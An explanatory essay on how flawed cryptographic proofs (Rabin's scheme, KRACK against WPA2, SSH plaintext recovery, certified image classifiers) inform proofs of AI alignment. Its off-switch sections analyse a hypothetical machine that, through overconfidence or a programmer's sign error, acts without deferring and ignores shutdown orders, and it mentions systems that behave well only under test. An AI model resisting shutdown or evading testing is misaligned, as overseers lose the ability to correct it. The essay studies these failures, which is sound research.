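# What Flawed Cryptographic Proofs Teach about Relying on Proofs of AI Alignment

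## What a security proof claims, and why it is compared with AI alignment

Cryptography is the study of how to keep information secret and prove who sent it when other people want to read or forge it. For a long time cryptographers treated a cipher as secure until somebody broke it. Since the late 1970s they have also published security proofs, which are mathematical arguments that breaking a system, under a stated model's definition of a break, is at least as hard as solving a stated problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Attackers later broke many of the systems that had such proofs.

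AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend and avoid harm, including systems more capable than the people who run them. Developers mostly check for this by testing, but some researchers want the stronger assurance of a proof that a system will stay within formally stated limits. Cryptographers have spent decades proving things about systems that intelligent opponents then try to break, so both sides of the debate over proofs for AI cite their record.

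### Model, assumption, reduction

Communications of the ACM's *What Does Provable Security Mean for Cryptographic Schemes?* explains the three steps cryptographers take to build a security proof. The first is to define a security model, which formally describes what an attacker can do and see, and what counts as a break. In public-key encryption, for example, the recipient publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt and keeps the decryption key secret. The weakest attacker worth considering has the public key and an encrypted message (a ciphertext). A stronger one can also send in ciphertexts and watch how the recipient reacts. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the strongest kind, the attacker can get any ciphertext decrypted except the one under attack.

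The model must also specify the attacker's goal. A break might mean recovering the whole message, or learning anything about it beyond its length. *Another Look at “Provable Security”* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2004) recounts how Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali turned the second, stricter definition into a game in the 1980s. The attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one of them, and wins by guessing which one it is noticeably more often than half the time.

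A security proof also depends on an assumption, which is an unproved statement. The classic example is that factoring large numbers is hard. The evidence for this is that many able people have looked for a fast factoring method that runs on an ordinary computer, and none has published one.

The core of the proof is the reduction, a program that would solve the problem assumed to be hard by calling any successful attack program as a subroutine. If the problem has no efficient solution, no efficient attack of that kind exists either. Koblitz and Menezes recommend thinking of the attacker as software rather than a person, since otherwise one starts to wonder whether it might refuse to cooperate.

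A security proof shows that if a certain problem is hard, no attacker of a specified kind can break the system in a specified way. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, a later survey of their own criticisms, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) say they prefer to call this a security "argument", because non-specialists take "proof" to mean that nothing remains to question. One attraction of this conditional form is that anyone who breaks the system inside its model also makes progress on a famous mathematical problem. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) quote Micali's comment on this point, "Either way, science wins", in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, a course at MIT.

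### Rabin's theorem

The earliest example is Rabin (1979), *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, which presented a public-key function with a proof that undoing it is as hard as factoring. The RSA system, which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had published the year before, came with no such proof. Anyone who can factor the RSA key can break RSA, but there might also be a way to break it without factoring.

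In the usual simplified version of Rabin's scheme, the owner of a key picks two large primes, p and q, keeps them secret and publishes their product n. A sender writes the message as a number x, squares it, divides by n and transmits the remainder, written x² mod n. (Rabin's own function was x(x + b) mod n for a published constant b, and completing the square turns it into plain squaring.)

If n = 77, which is 7 × 11, a sender who encrypts 9 computes 81, subtracts 77 and transmits 4. The owner, who knows the primes, can easily find square roots modulo each one. Modulo 7 the roots of 4 are 2 and 5, and modulo 11 they are 2 and 9. Combining these gives four numbers whose squares leave remainder 4 when divided by 77: 2, 9, 68 and 75. The owner keeps whichever makes sense as a message.

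Rabin proved that anyone who can find these roots can also find the primes. Suppose a program takes n and a remainder and returns one of the remainder's square roots. Koblitz and Menezes call the person who uses it Sam. Sam picks a random number x, squares it, divides by n and gives the program the remainder. The program receives no other information about x, and Sam was equally likely to have started from any of the four roots. So half the time it returns x or n − x, which doesn't help him, and half the time it returns one of the other two roots.

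Call such a root m. Since x² and m² leave the same remainder, n divides x² − m², which equals (x − m)(x + m). But n divides neither bracket, because m is neither x nor n − x. One of the two primes must therefore divide x − m and the other x + m. The greatest common divisor of x − m and n is then a prime factor of n, and Euclid's algorithm finds it quickly even for enormous numbers.

With x = 9 the remainder is 4. If the program returns 2, Sam computes gcd(9 − 2, 77) = 7 and has factored 77. If it returns 75, he computes gcd(75 − 9, 77) = 11, which also factors 77. If it returns 9 or 68, he gets 77 or 1, which doesn't help, and he tries again with a new x. The chance that he still hasn't factored 77 after k tries is 1 in 2^k, so the chance that twenty tries all fail is less than one in a million.

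Rabin also calculated how many steps Sam would need to factor n. If the program takes F(n) steps, Sam needs about 2F(n) + 2 log₂ n on average. Even a program that works on only one remainder in a thousand lets him factor n in about 2,000 F(n) steps. Rabin considered this stronger result important in practice because a forger can generate payment instructions by computer until he finds one he can sign. A system that was hard to break in general but easy in one percent of cases would therefore be commercially unacceptable. His theorem rules out this weakness as long as factoring remains infeasible.

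### One decrypted message

Soon afterwards Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, noticed that an attacker who can get a message decrypted can take Sam's place, with the owner of the key in place of the program.

The attacker picks 9, squares it modulo 77 to get 4, and persuades the owner to decrypt 4. The owner replies with a square root of 4, in this case 2. The attacker computes gcd(9 − 2, 77) = 7 and divides 77 by 7 to get 11, which gives him the private key. He can then read every message, past or future, encrypted with the matching public key. If the owner had replied with 9 or 68, the attacker would have learned nothing and needed another exchange. After k exchanges he succeeds with probability 1 − 2^−k.

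This attack does not contradict Rabin's theorem. Finding square roots without the primes is still as hard as factoring. The theorem covers only attackers who get no help from someone who has the primes, and this attacker has obtained a root from such a person. The case is instructive because the attack and the reduction are the same procedure. The steps that show the scheme to be as strong as factoring also reveal the key once the owner supplies a root. Basic RSA is also vulnerable to a chosen-ciphertext attack, but the attacker learns only one message and not the key. He disguises the ciphertext he wants to read by multiplying it by the encryption of a random number, has the product decrypted, and divides out the random number.

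Koblitz and Menezes argue that even a sensible owner might decrypt messages for an attacker, because the request can look legitimate, for instance when it comes from a former business partner or from a user who claims to have lost data in a crash. Their more serious point is that real attackers often get part of what a full decryption would give them, such as an error message, and a system that withstands the full attack also withstands these partial ones.

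Rabin had seen part of the danger. In discussing digital signatures (numbers that only the key's owner can compute and anyone can check), he noted that an adversary might send messages to the signer to try to learn the factors from the replies. He did not think the threat was serious, because the signer first compresses each message to a scrambled number. He still had the signer append a random string, a protection that plain encryption by squaring lacks. With 60 random bits, the adversary has no effective control over the number whose root the signer computes.

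Paillier and Villar, in *Trading One-Wayness against Chosen-Ciphertext Security in Factoring-Based Encryption*, proved that the problem extends well beyond Rabin's scheme. Suppose a scheme's public key is a single number n, and a reduction shows that recovering messages is as hard as factoring n, calling the attack program only on that same n. Then an attacker with access to decryptions can factor n by running the reduction and using the owner's replies in place of the attack program's. The conditions matter because not every scheme as hard to break as factoring can be attacked this way. Hugh Williams had claimed in 1980 that every such scheme could be, but Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest found the simple proof of that claim to be wrong. Dolev, Dwork and Naor later built a scheme, with more than one number in its public key, that resists chosen-ciphertext attacks if factoring is hard.

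A simpler remedy is to append random digits r to the message m before squaring. The owner's reply then reveals only m, not the full root (m followed by r), so the attacker doesn't have the root needed for the subtraction. Later constructions, such as the one in *Practical Chosen Ciphertext Secure Encryption from Factoring*, are still based on Rabin's squaring function.

### The parts of an alignment guarantee

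An alignment guarantee is a proved statement that an AI system will satisfy a formally stated safety condition under given assumptions. No one has produced one for a general-purpose AI system. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describe three components that such a guarantee would need.

The specification is the formal statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers routinely write specifications for narrow systems, for example that a robot avoids collisions with at least a given probability. It is far harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and because people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0, meaning no specification, to level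 7, which would encode everything humans might want in all contexts.

The world model is the formal description of the environment the system acts in. Without one, a proof can connect the system's inputs only to its outputs, but a proof that nobody comes to harm has to connect inputs to outcomes. World models might range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to one that engineers have verified against the laws of physics. People are hard to model, so the proposal is to require the safety condition to hold for every human behaviour in a stated set, instead of predicting exactly what people will do.

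The verifier provides the guarantee. The strongest form is an auditable formal proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Weaker forms include an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that bound that improves with more computing time.

Dalrymple and colleagues want all this because they think testing cannot give high confidence. Testers can miss faults that users then find. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release. Any conclusion from tests also depends on the test inputs resembling those the system will meet later. A system that could recognise a test might behave well only during the test.

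The parts of an alignment guarantee correspond fairly well to those of a security proof. The specification corresponds to the definition of a break, the world model to the description of what can happen, and the verifier's certificate to the reduction. The assumptions are different in kind, however. Rabin needed to assume only one statement about arithmetic, while an alignment guarantee depends on the accuracy of the whole world model, a large set of claims about machines and people that nobody expects to be all exactly true.

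Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including this doubt in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the specification should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. When ε is one in a thousand, that bound is about 0.90 over a hundred steps and about 0.37 over a thousand, so a flawless proof about a rather good model can still give weak assurance over a long run. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least lets people examine those beliefs.

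### How the comparison arose

The comparison is older than this proposal. The cryptographers Degabriele, Paterson and Watson asked in *Provable Security in the Real World* (2011) why attacks on real systems kept appearing three decades after provable security had supposedly turned cryptography into a science. The cryptographer Wei Dai recommended their then-recent review to people who hoped to prove an advanced AI safe. He feared that someone would prove a design safe and that the proof, or its formal definition of safety, would then turn out to be wrong, as still happens in cryptography. He expected proofs about AI to be more error-prone than those in cryptography, and he doubted that researchers would have decades to refine their techniques, as cryptographers had.

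One reply to him was that proofs that an algorithm computes what it should seem to fail much less often than proofs that a cipher is unbreakable, so we shouldn't assume that proofs about AI would fail as often as proofs about ciphers. That dispute is still open, and it affects how much flawed cryptographic proofs can teach us about proofs of AI alignment.

In October 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, made the comparison at more length in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. He gave three reasons why the phrase "provable security" misleads. First, proofs in Rabin's style depend on problems that people only assume to be hard. Second, the formal requirements may miss something an attacker can do or see, as Rivest's observation showed,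 and they usually ignore side channels, which leak information through parts of the real system outside the model, such as a computer's power consumption. Third, a published proof may contain a mistake.

Muehlhauser then turned from security to what MIRI called Friendly AI, an AI with more than human ability that does what is good for people. He argued that nobody could be fully certain that a formal specification of friendliness captured everything people care about, or that the reasoning was free of error. He thought the specification would be much harder to get right than in cryptography, because writing it requires philosophy, which humans have a poor record at. He still thought proofs were useful, because they give more precision than any other method and complement testing. He wrote that an AI nobody had proved correct "definitely won't work", while one with a proof might. The cryptographic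 evidence in his post does not support the first claim, because the post only shows proved systems failing and gives no count of how unproved ones fared.

He also quoted a 2005 message in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, explained the appeal of proof for an AI that rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky argued that if the logical system is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because extra steps do not add chances of failure. This is right about the steps, but Rivest's attack did not exploit an error in any step of Rabin's proof, so a longer or more carefully checked version would not have prevented it.

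Cryptographers have since made the comparison too. In their MIT course, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan propose applying the method of cryptography to questions of trust in machine learning, including alignment. The method is to define the task, model the adversary, define what "trustworthy" means, and then prove either that a solution is trustworthy if an assumption holds or that no solution can be trustworthy. They also warn students to expect different adversaries and new hard problems.

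Koblitz and Menezes sort the ways security proofs fall short by the component at fault, and a similar division into four works for AI. The definition may be wrong, so that the proof is sound but considers an attacker weaker than the real one, or uses a specification that permits the harm people feared. The proof may leave out part of the system, such as a server's error messages or the hardware on which an AI runs. An assumption may be false, such as one about the hardness of a mathematical problem or the accuracy of a world model. Or the reasoning may contain an error, which human readers can miss and a faulty proof-checking program can accept.

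## Proofs about the wrong definition

Rabin's theorem did not cover attackers who could get messages decrypted, and cryptographers responded by defining stronger attackers. A definition can also be wrong about what the attacker must not achieve. This happened with WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks for over a decade. Researchers proved its central exchange of messages secure in 2005, and in 2017 two other researchers broke the protocol without contradicting the proof.

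### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a laptop or phone (the client) joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, the device that connects it to the network. This 4-way handshake dates from 2003 and is part of 802.11i, an amendment to the Wi-Fi standard. The client and access point already share a secret, which in a home network they derive from the password. The handshake lets each check that the other knows the secret, and gives them a fresh session key.

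In message 1 the access point sends a random number. The client picks its own random number and computes the session key from the shared secret, both random numbers and both devices' hardware addresses. It sends its random number in message 2 so that the access point can compute the same key. Message 3 carries a separate key for broadcast traffic, and message 4 confirms receipt. The client then installs the session key, meaning it hands the key to the software that encrypts ordinary data. The access point does the same after receiving message 4.

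The encryption software gives each packet a number, called a nonce. It mixes the nonce with the session key to produce a string of bits, the keystream, and combines the keystream with the data. Installing a key sets the packet counter to zero, and the counter goes up by one for each packet, so no nonce should occur twice under one key.

In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005) analysed 802.11i with a logic designed for network protocols. They proved each part separately, and their result held for various ways of recovering from failures. Stanford Security Lab's *Protocol Composition Logic (PCL)* lists the properties the group proved for 802.11i as authentication, meaning that each side really is talking to the other, and secrecy, meaning that nobody else learns the session key. The same line of work had already found serious vulnerabilities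 in 802.11i, which the standards body fixed.

Cryptographers had separately proved that WPA2's main encryption method, AES-CCMP, is secure as long as no nonce repeats under the same key.

### Installing the same key twice

If message 4 is lost, the access point sends message 3 again, and the standard requires the client to accept it. A client that has already installed the key then reinstalls it, which resets the packet counter, so the next packets reuse earlier numbers. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker can make this happen at will. Their attack became known as KRACK.

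The attacker first has to get between the client and the access point. The session key depends on the access point's hardware address, so a fake access point with a different address would make the two sides compute different keys. He therefore copies the real access point, including its address, on a different radio channel. He lets messages 1 to 3 through and blocks message 4. The client has finished its part of the handshake, so it installs the key and starts sending data. The access point has received no reply, so it sends message 3 again. The attacker chooses when to pass this on, and the longer he waits, the more nonces repeat. The client checks a counter in message 3, so it would reject the old copy, but it accepts the new one because the access point generated it with a new counter value.

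Reusing a nonce repeats the keystream. The client encrypts data by combining it with the keystream, which gives a 1 where the two bits differ and a 0 where they agree. Suppose the keystream for packet 1 begins 0110 and the data begins 1010, so the client transmits 1100. After the reinstallation it encrypts new data, 0011, with the same keystream and transmits 0101. Network messages often have predictable parts, so the attacker may be able to guess the first piece of data. He can then combine 1100 with 1010 to get the keystream, 0110, and combine that with 0101 to get the new data, 0011.

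The damage depended on the encryption method and the device. Against AES-CCMP the attacker could decrypt and replay packets but not forge them, which was enough to hijack connections and insert malicious content into unencrypted web pages. Some versions of the Wi-Fi software on Linux and Android were far more vulnerable. They erased the key from memory after installing it, as a remark in the standard suggested, and when they received message 3 again they installed a key made entirely of zeros. Vanhoef estimated that half of all Android smartphones had this fault. The underlying flaw was in the standard's design, and Windows and iOS resisted the attack on the 4-way handshake because they violated the standard by ignoring repeated copies of message 3. They were still vulnerable to a related attack on the handshake that renews the broadcast key.

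In a white paper on the attack, Vanhoef explains why it is compatible with the proofs. Secrecy and authentication hold throughout the attack, because the attacker never learns the session key and can't forge handshake messages to pose as either side. The proofs did not model when a client should install the key it has negotiated, and they don't rule out installing it twice. Vanhoef (2017) notes in his conference slides that researchers had proved the handshake secure and the encryption secure, but had not proved the combination secure.

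The encryption proof assumed that nonces never repeat, so one could also describe the same failure as a false assumption. But the handshake had to make this assumption true, and the definition of a secure handshake didn't require it to. If the definition had also required a client to install each session key at most once, the proof would have failed and exposed the flaw.

### The off-switch game

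An off switch for an AI system is useful only if the system leaves it working. One argument that it might not is that almost any objective gives a machine a reason to stay on, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small mathematical game to find conditions under which a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

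In the game, a machine is considering an action whose value to a human, U, may be positive or negative. The human knows U. The machine aims to maximize U but has only a probability distribution over it. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off.

Theorem 1 concerns a human who always allows the action when U is positive and always stops it when U is negative. Waiting then keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with 0, so it is never worse than acting. It is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to both signs. The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is the smaller of the expected loss that the human prevents and the expected gain that she allows. The same argument shows that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker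 on average.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring to a perfect human is worth 6, because she lets the good action through and blocks the bad one. If she instead makes the wrong choice with probability q, the good action goes ahead with probability 1 − q and the bad one with probability q, so deferring is worth 6(1 − q) − 4q = 6 − 10q. That beats acting only when q is below 0.4. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a similar simplification, with one probability for the human's preference and another for whether she acts rationally.

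Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version in their Theorem 2. It assumes that the machine's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that the human is more likely to allow an action the more it is worth. The advantage of waiting is then σ² times the average rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with U, minus |μ| times the probability that she overrides the machine's best guess. The machine therefore has more reason to wait when it is uncertain about U, and less when the human chooses erratically. Their example of an erratic human is a toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car, who should not be given an off switch.

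All of this depends on the machine's probabilities being right. Suppose the true chance of a good outcome is still 0.6, but the machine puts it at 0.95. It now values acting at 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 and deferring at 9.5 − 10q, so it defers only if q is below 0.05. In general, a machine that gives the good outcome a probability p above one half will defer only to a human who errs less often than 1 − p. If the human errs one time in ten, deferring to her is actually worth 5 and acting is worth 2. The machine calculates 8.5 for deferring and 9 for acting, so it acts. The action is harmful in four cases out of ten, and the human would have stopped nine in ten of those.

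The theorems remain true, because they assume that the machine's belief matches the distribution U is actually drawn from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an overconfident machine would be hard to correct, and they left errors in the machine's model to future work. They also noted that a machine with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats these conditions and treats the result as weaker if any of them weakens.

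### A sign error

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a programming mistake can remove the machine's incentive to defer to the human.

Carey's machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 if θ, a hidden fact about the human's preferences, equals 0, and −50 if θ equals 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. A correctly programmed machine computes the value of the risky action as 2 − 52θ. With probability 0.1, the programmers have made a sign error and the machine computes 2 + 52θ instead.

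For the faulty machine, the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ and whatever the human recommends. In 5 percent of games the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which is an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since she can't gain more than 2 in any game, she loses on average whatever strategy she uses. Adding a shutdown option after the first step doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to follow an instruction to shut down either. The machine is still uncertain about θ, with the right prior, and still treats the human's orders as evidence, but the evidence no longer affects its decision.

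He then tried several repairs. If the programmers hard-code the machine to shut down on command, the human can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown. She gets 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty machine can reach its goal while avoiding the switch, it does so and the losses return. A large reward for shutting down makes the correct machine shut down too, so the human gets nothing. A subtler scheme rewards the machine for shutting down with exactly what it would have expected to get by continuing, but the machine then avoids the switch if doing so brings even a tiny benefit.

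Carey also considered a check that others had proposed, in which the machine follows human orders for a trial period, tests whether its model predicts them, and defers permanently if it doesn't. This check can fail if the model treats two different actions as one and the machine, when choosing for itself, always performs the worse of the two. The human keeps ordering the better action, the model predicts her orders perfectly, and once the trial ends the machine performs the worse action every time.

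Carey picked numbers that make the game a losing one for the human. If one machine in a hundred had a sign error, instead of one in ten, the same game without a switch would be worth about 1.2 to the human. His example shows that such failures are possible but doesn't estimate how common they would be. But his main objection doesn't depend on these numbers. People want an off switch for when every other safeguard has failed, including the machine's own model of what they value. The theorem shows that deferring is best by the machine's own calculation, so it is least useful when that calculation is wrong. Carey recommended a small, simple shutdown module, with code that people could verify, that works even when the rest of the system contains large errors and that the machine has no incentive to remove. He thought it quite feasible to describe such systems within CIRL.

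Later papers have mostly modified the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and reduces the machine's choice to five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) argues that earlier versions did not properly model a machine learning what people prefer from what they do, and treats the human's behaviour as a signal instead. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber and colleagues, lets the human and the machine see different things. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), it shows that private information can make even a machine with the right goals resist shutdown. The worked example suggests why. A human who can't see what the machine sees will err more often, and past some error rate a machine that wants the best for her does better by ignoring her.

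*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on Garber's version but changes the property to be proved. An off switch counts as functional in a given situation if waiting for the human and receiving the order "off" leads to a shutdown. Under this definition, a small set of goals that includes more than guessing what people want is enough to guarantee that the machine accepts correction. This is closer to what Carey asked for because the definition mentions the switch itself. The programmers still have to give the machine those goals without mistakes, and Carey's example begins with a mistake by the programmers.

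### Certificates for image classifiers

Machine learning had a version of this problem around 2020. Image classifiers can mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to notice, so researchers looked for classifiers that come with a proof against this. The proof is a certificate for each picture, guaranteeing that every picture within a given distance of it gets the same label.

Randomised smoothing, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published it in 2019, adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If a fraction p of the copies get that label, the certified distance is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the distance is about 0.64. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a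 scale from 0 to 1.

This definition of a small change is convenient, but it doesn't match what people see. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values. Brightening each value by one step out of 255 moves the picture a distance of about 1.5, more than twice the certified range, although no viewer would notice. The label may well stay the same, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

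Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein exploited this gap in *Breaking Certified Defenses* (2020). They searched for smooth changes of colour and brightness, like a faint shadow across the picture, which are large by the formal measure but hard to see. Their method alters the picture until all nearby pictures get the same wrong label, so the classifier issues a certificate along with its mistake. The certificate is valid because it covers only further changes to the picture the classifier received, which the attacker had already altered. The theorem guarantees that the label is stable, but people wanted to know that it was right. The attack doesn't rely on rounding errors or faults in the verifying program.

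Researchers have also derived certificates for rotations, blurring and changes of brightness. Each certificate covers only the changes its definition lists, so someone still has to think of a change before anyone can prove it harmless.

### How people discover that a definition is wrong

The Wi-Fi discovery began with a doubt about whether the proof settled the matter. In his talk *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse*, Vanhoef (2017) recalled being asked at his PhD defence in July 2016 whether he was sure that WPA2 with AES, which he recommended, was secure. It seemed so, since it had a proof and had gone 14 years without an attack. He then turned to a line of code that installs a key and asked what happens if that line runs a second time. The 2005 proof had been in print for about twelve years when he and Piessens published the answer.

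Fixing the definition took longer than finding the attack. *Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) showed that attackers could still force clients to reinstall the broadcast key by combining handshake messages with the messages that manage a device's sleep mode. It concluded that preventing reinstallation was harder than expected and called for formal models of the standard. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) provided one covering both handshakes, sleep mode, the encryption and their interactions. The paper describes its model as the first detailed enough to detect KRACK. It also gave the first argument in any formalism that the patched protocol meets its security claims. The standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, and its mechanisms interact so closely that Cremers and colleagues see little hope of analysing them one at a time, as the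 2005 proof did.

Researchers can also test a definition by checking whether a system known to be broken satisfies it. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties* (2020) describes such a test, in which researchers modelled versions of the handshake that are vulnerable to KRACK and ran them through Tamarin, a program that automatically checks security properties of protocols. The vulnerable models violated none of the security properties in the standard, so the list of properties was too weak. The researchers added a property that vulnerable systems fail, and found that enforcing it stops the attacks. However, they needed to know the attack first. Carey did something similar for a machine that nobody had yet built, by assuming it contained a plausible mistake and checking whether the guarantee still delivered a working off switch.

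This kind of test matters more now that AI systems write formal statements as well as proofs. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, describe an experiment in which researchers gave translation programs deliberately wrong arithmetic steps. One step was "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51", where the correct value is 45. One program translated this into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, with x as a natural number. Since 3^x = 5 is never true for a natural number, the false claim becomes provable. The researchers found silent changes of this kind in every specially trained translator they tested, and most often in those that were best at translating correct statements. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which 89.5 percent of an AI agent's graduate-level statements passed Lean's checks, but only 60.5 percent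 had the intended meaning. In another study, of specifications for computer programs, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

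## Proofs that leave out part of the system

The 2005 Wi-Fi proof didn't expose the flaw because its definition of a secure handshake was too weak. A proof with a good definition can still mislead if its model omits some of the real system's inputs or outputs. As Muehlhauser noted, proofs usually leave out these side channels. The best-known ones are physical. A computer's power consumption, running time and use of shared memory can all depend on the secret key it is using. Communications of the ACM gives the example of ElGamal, a public-key encryption scheme whose usual proof covers attackers who have only the public key. A side-channel attack on ElGamal in OpenPGP, a widely used encryption standard, can recover the decryption key.

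Some side channels need no physical measurement. In SSH, an attacker could read secret text by counting how many bytes a server accepted before it reported an error.

### Counting bytes in SSH

SSH (Secure Shell) is the protocol that administrators use to log in to servers over the internet. It sends data in packets, each beginning with a four-byte number that gives its length. SSH encrypts this number along with the data so that an eavesdropper can't easily see where one packet ends and the next begins. Each packet ends with a message authentication code (MAC), which lets the receiver detect tampering because only someone with the shared key can compute it.

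In 2002 the cryptographers Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre published a formal analysis of this packet format. They showed that SSH, as the standard described it, was insecure by Goldwasser and Micali's strict definition if the attacker had enough control over the network. They also proposed several small changes and proved that any one of them made the protocol secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks.

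Seven years later, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson showed in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* how to recover parts of the encrypted text. SSH connections then mostly used a method called CBC, which encrypts data in blocks, typically of 16 bytes. To decrypt a block, the receiver runs the cipher backwards on it and combines the result, bit by bit, with the previous block of ciphertext. The attacker copies a block he wants to read and sends it to the server as the start of a new packet. Running the cipher backwards gives the same result as before, but the server now combines it with a different previous block. The attacker has seen both previous blocks on the network, so if he learns any bits of the server's decrypted text, he can work out the same bits of the original.

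The attacker learns the first four characters of the secret block from the length field. The server reads the first 32 bits of the decrypted block as the packet's length. It can't check the MAC until the whole packet has arrived, so it waits for that many bytes. The attacker sends random bytes, one block at a time, until the server has enough, finds that the MAC is wrong and reports an error. Suppose the error comes after the attacker has sent 16 bytes in place of the MAC and then 64 blocks (1,024 bytes). The first block already held 12 of the bytes that the length field counts, so the field must have contained 1,036. The attacker writes 1,036 as 32 bits and combines it with the two previous blocks to get the four characters.

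This would always work if the server accepted any length, although the attacker would have to send about two gigabytes on average. OpenSSH and its derivatives then made up more than 80 percent of SSH implementations on the internet. OpenSSH rejected lengths above 2^18 bytes and lengths that did not fill a whole number of blocks. The decrypted length was effectively random, so it passed both checks with probability about 2^−18, or one in 262,144. When it did, the attacker got 32 bits of text. Another version of the attack got 14 bits with probability 2^−14, or one in 16,384. OpenSSH sent an error message when the length was out of range but closed the connection silently when the length didn't fit the blocks. If no error message arrived, the attacker knew that the length was in range and so its first 14 bits were zeros.

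Each failed attempt ends the connection, so the attack is most dangerous where a program automatically reconnects and resends the same secret, such as a password. An attacker would then need about 2^18 connections to recover 32 bits, or at most 16,400 if he timed the injected block carefully. Albrecht and colleagues altered a server so that random lengths passed the first check about one time in four, and their attack on it reliably recovered 32 bits. Against the unaltered server, they recovered 14 bits several times but never 32 in the time they had.

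### What the SSH model left out

Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre had modelled decryption as a single operation that takes a complete ciphertext and returns either a message or one standard error. Their model had no length field and no packets that arrive in pieces. Albrecht and colleagues worked out what would have happened if OpenSSH had adopted the repaired versions in the most obvious way. One repaired version sends a fresh random starting block, unencrypted, with every packet. It would have been easier to attack than the original, because the attacker could choose the starting block and be certain to recover 32 bits within 16,400 connections. Three other repaired versions resist the attack, but the proofs gave users no reason to prefer them, because the model left out the feature that separates them from the vulnerable version.

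Allowing only one error message wouldn't have been enough either. The server decrypts the packet, decodes it and then checks the MAC, so it returns an error sooner when an early step fails than when a later one does. Degabriele and colleagues concluded in 2011 that leaving one small detail out of a formal analysis can greatly affect how it applies in practice. The slides *Reconciling Provable Security and Practical Cryptography A Programming Language Perspective* quote that conclusion and explain that proofs are about descriptions of algorithms, whereas attackers target the code that runs.

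Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, extended the model to cover the attack. In their model, the receiver collects ciphertext as it arrives and decrypts the length field to determine how much more it needs. Under reasonable assumptions about the cipher and the MAC, they proved that SSH is secure in this model when it uses counter mode, in which the cipher produces a keystream, as in Wi-Fi.

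From version 5.2, an OpenSSH server that found a fault also kept reading until 2^18 bytes had arrived before closing the connection, so an attacker could no longer learn anything by counting bytes. In 2016, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues showed in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* that timing still revealed whether the length was valid. The server computed one MAC before closing if the length was invalid, but if it was valid, the server computed a MAC over the packet, found it wrong, and then computed another over the full 2^18 bytes. On their test machine, the process took about 880 microseconds with one MAC and 1,500 with two. An attacker who can measure this difference gets 18 bits with probability 2^−19. The test ran client and server on the same computer, which is the best case for the attacker, but researchers had already detected much smaller differences over real networks. OpenSSH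 7.3 made the two times roughly equal, although small differences remain.

The same paper gives security proofs for three newer encryption modes, in a model that follows OpenSSH's code closely and allows for ciphertext arriving in fragments. The work was careful enough to uncover a mistake in an earlier definition of security, under which every scheme was open to a trivial attack. Even so, Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk (2023), in *Terrapin Attack*, found another attack, which deletes packets from the start of an encrypted SSH connection without either side noticing.

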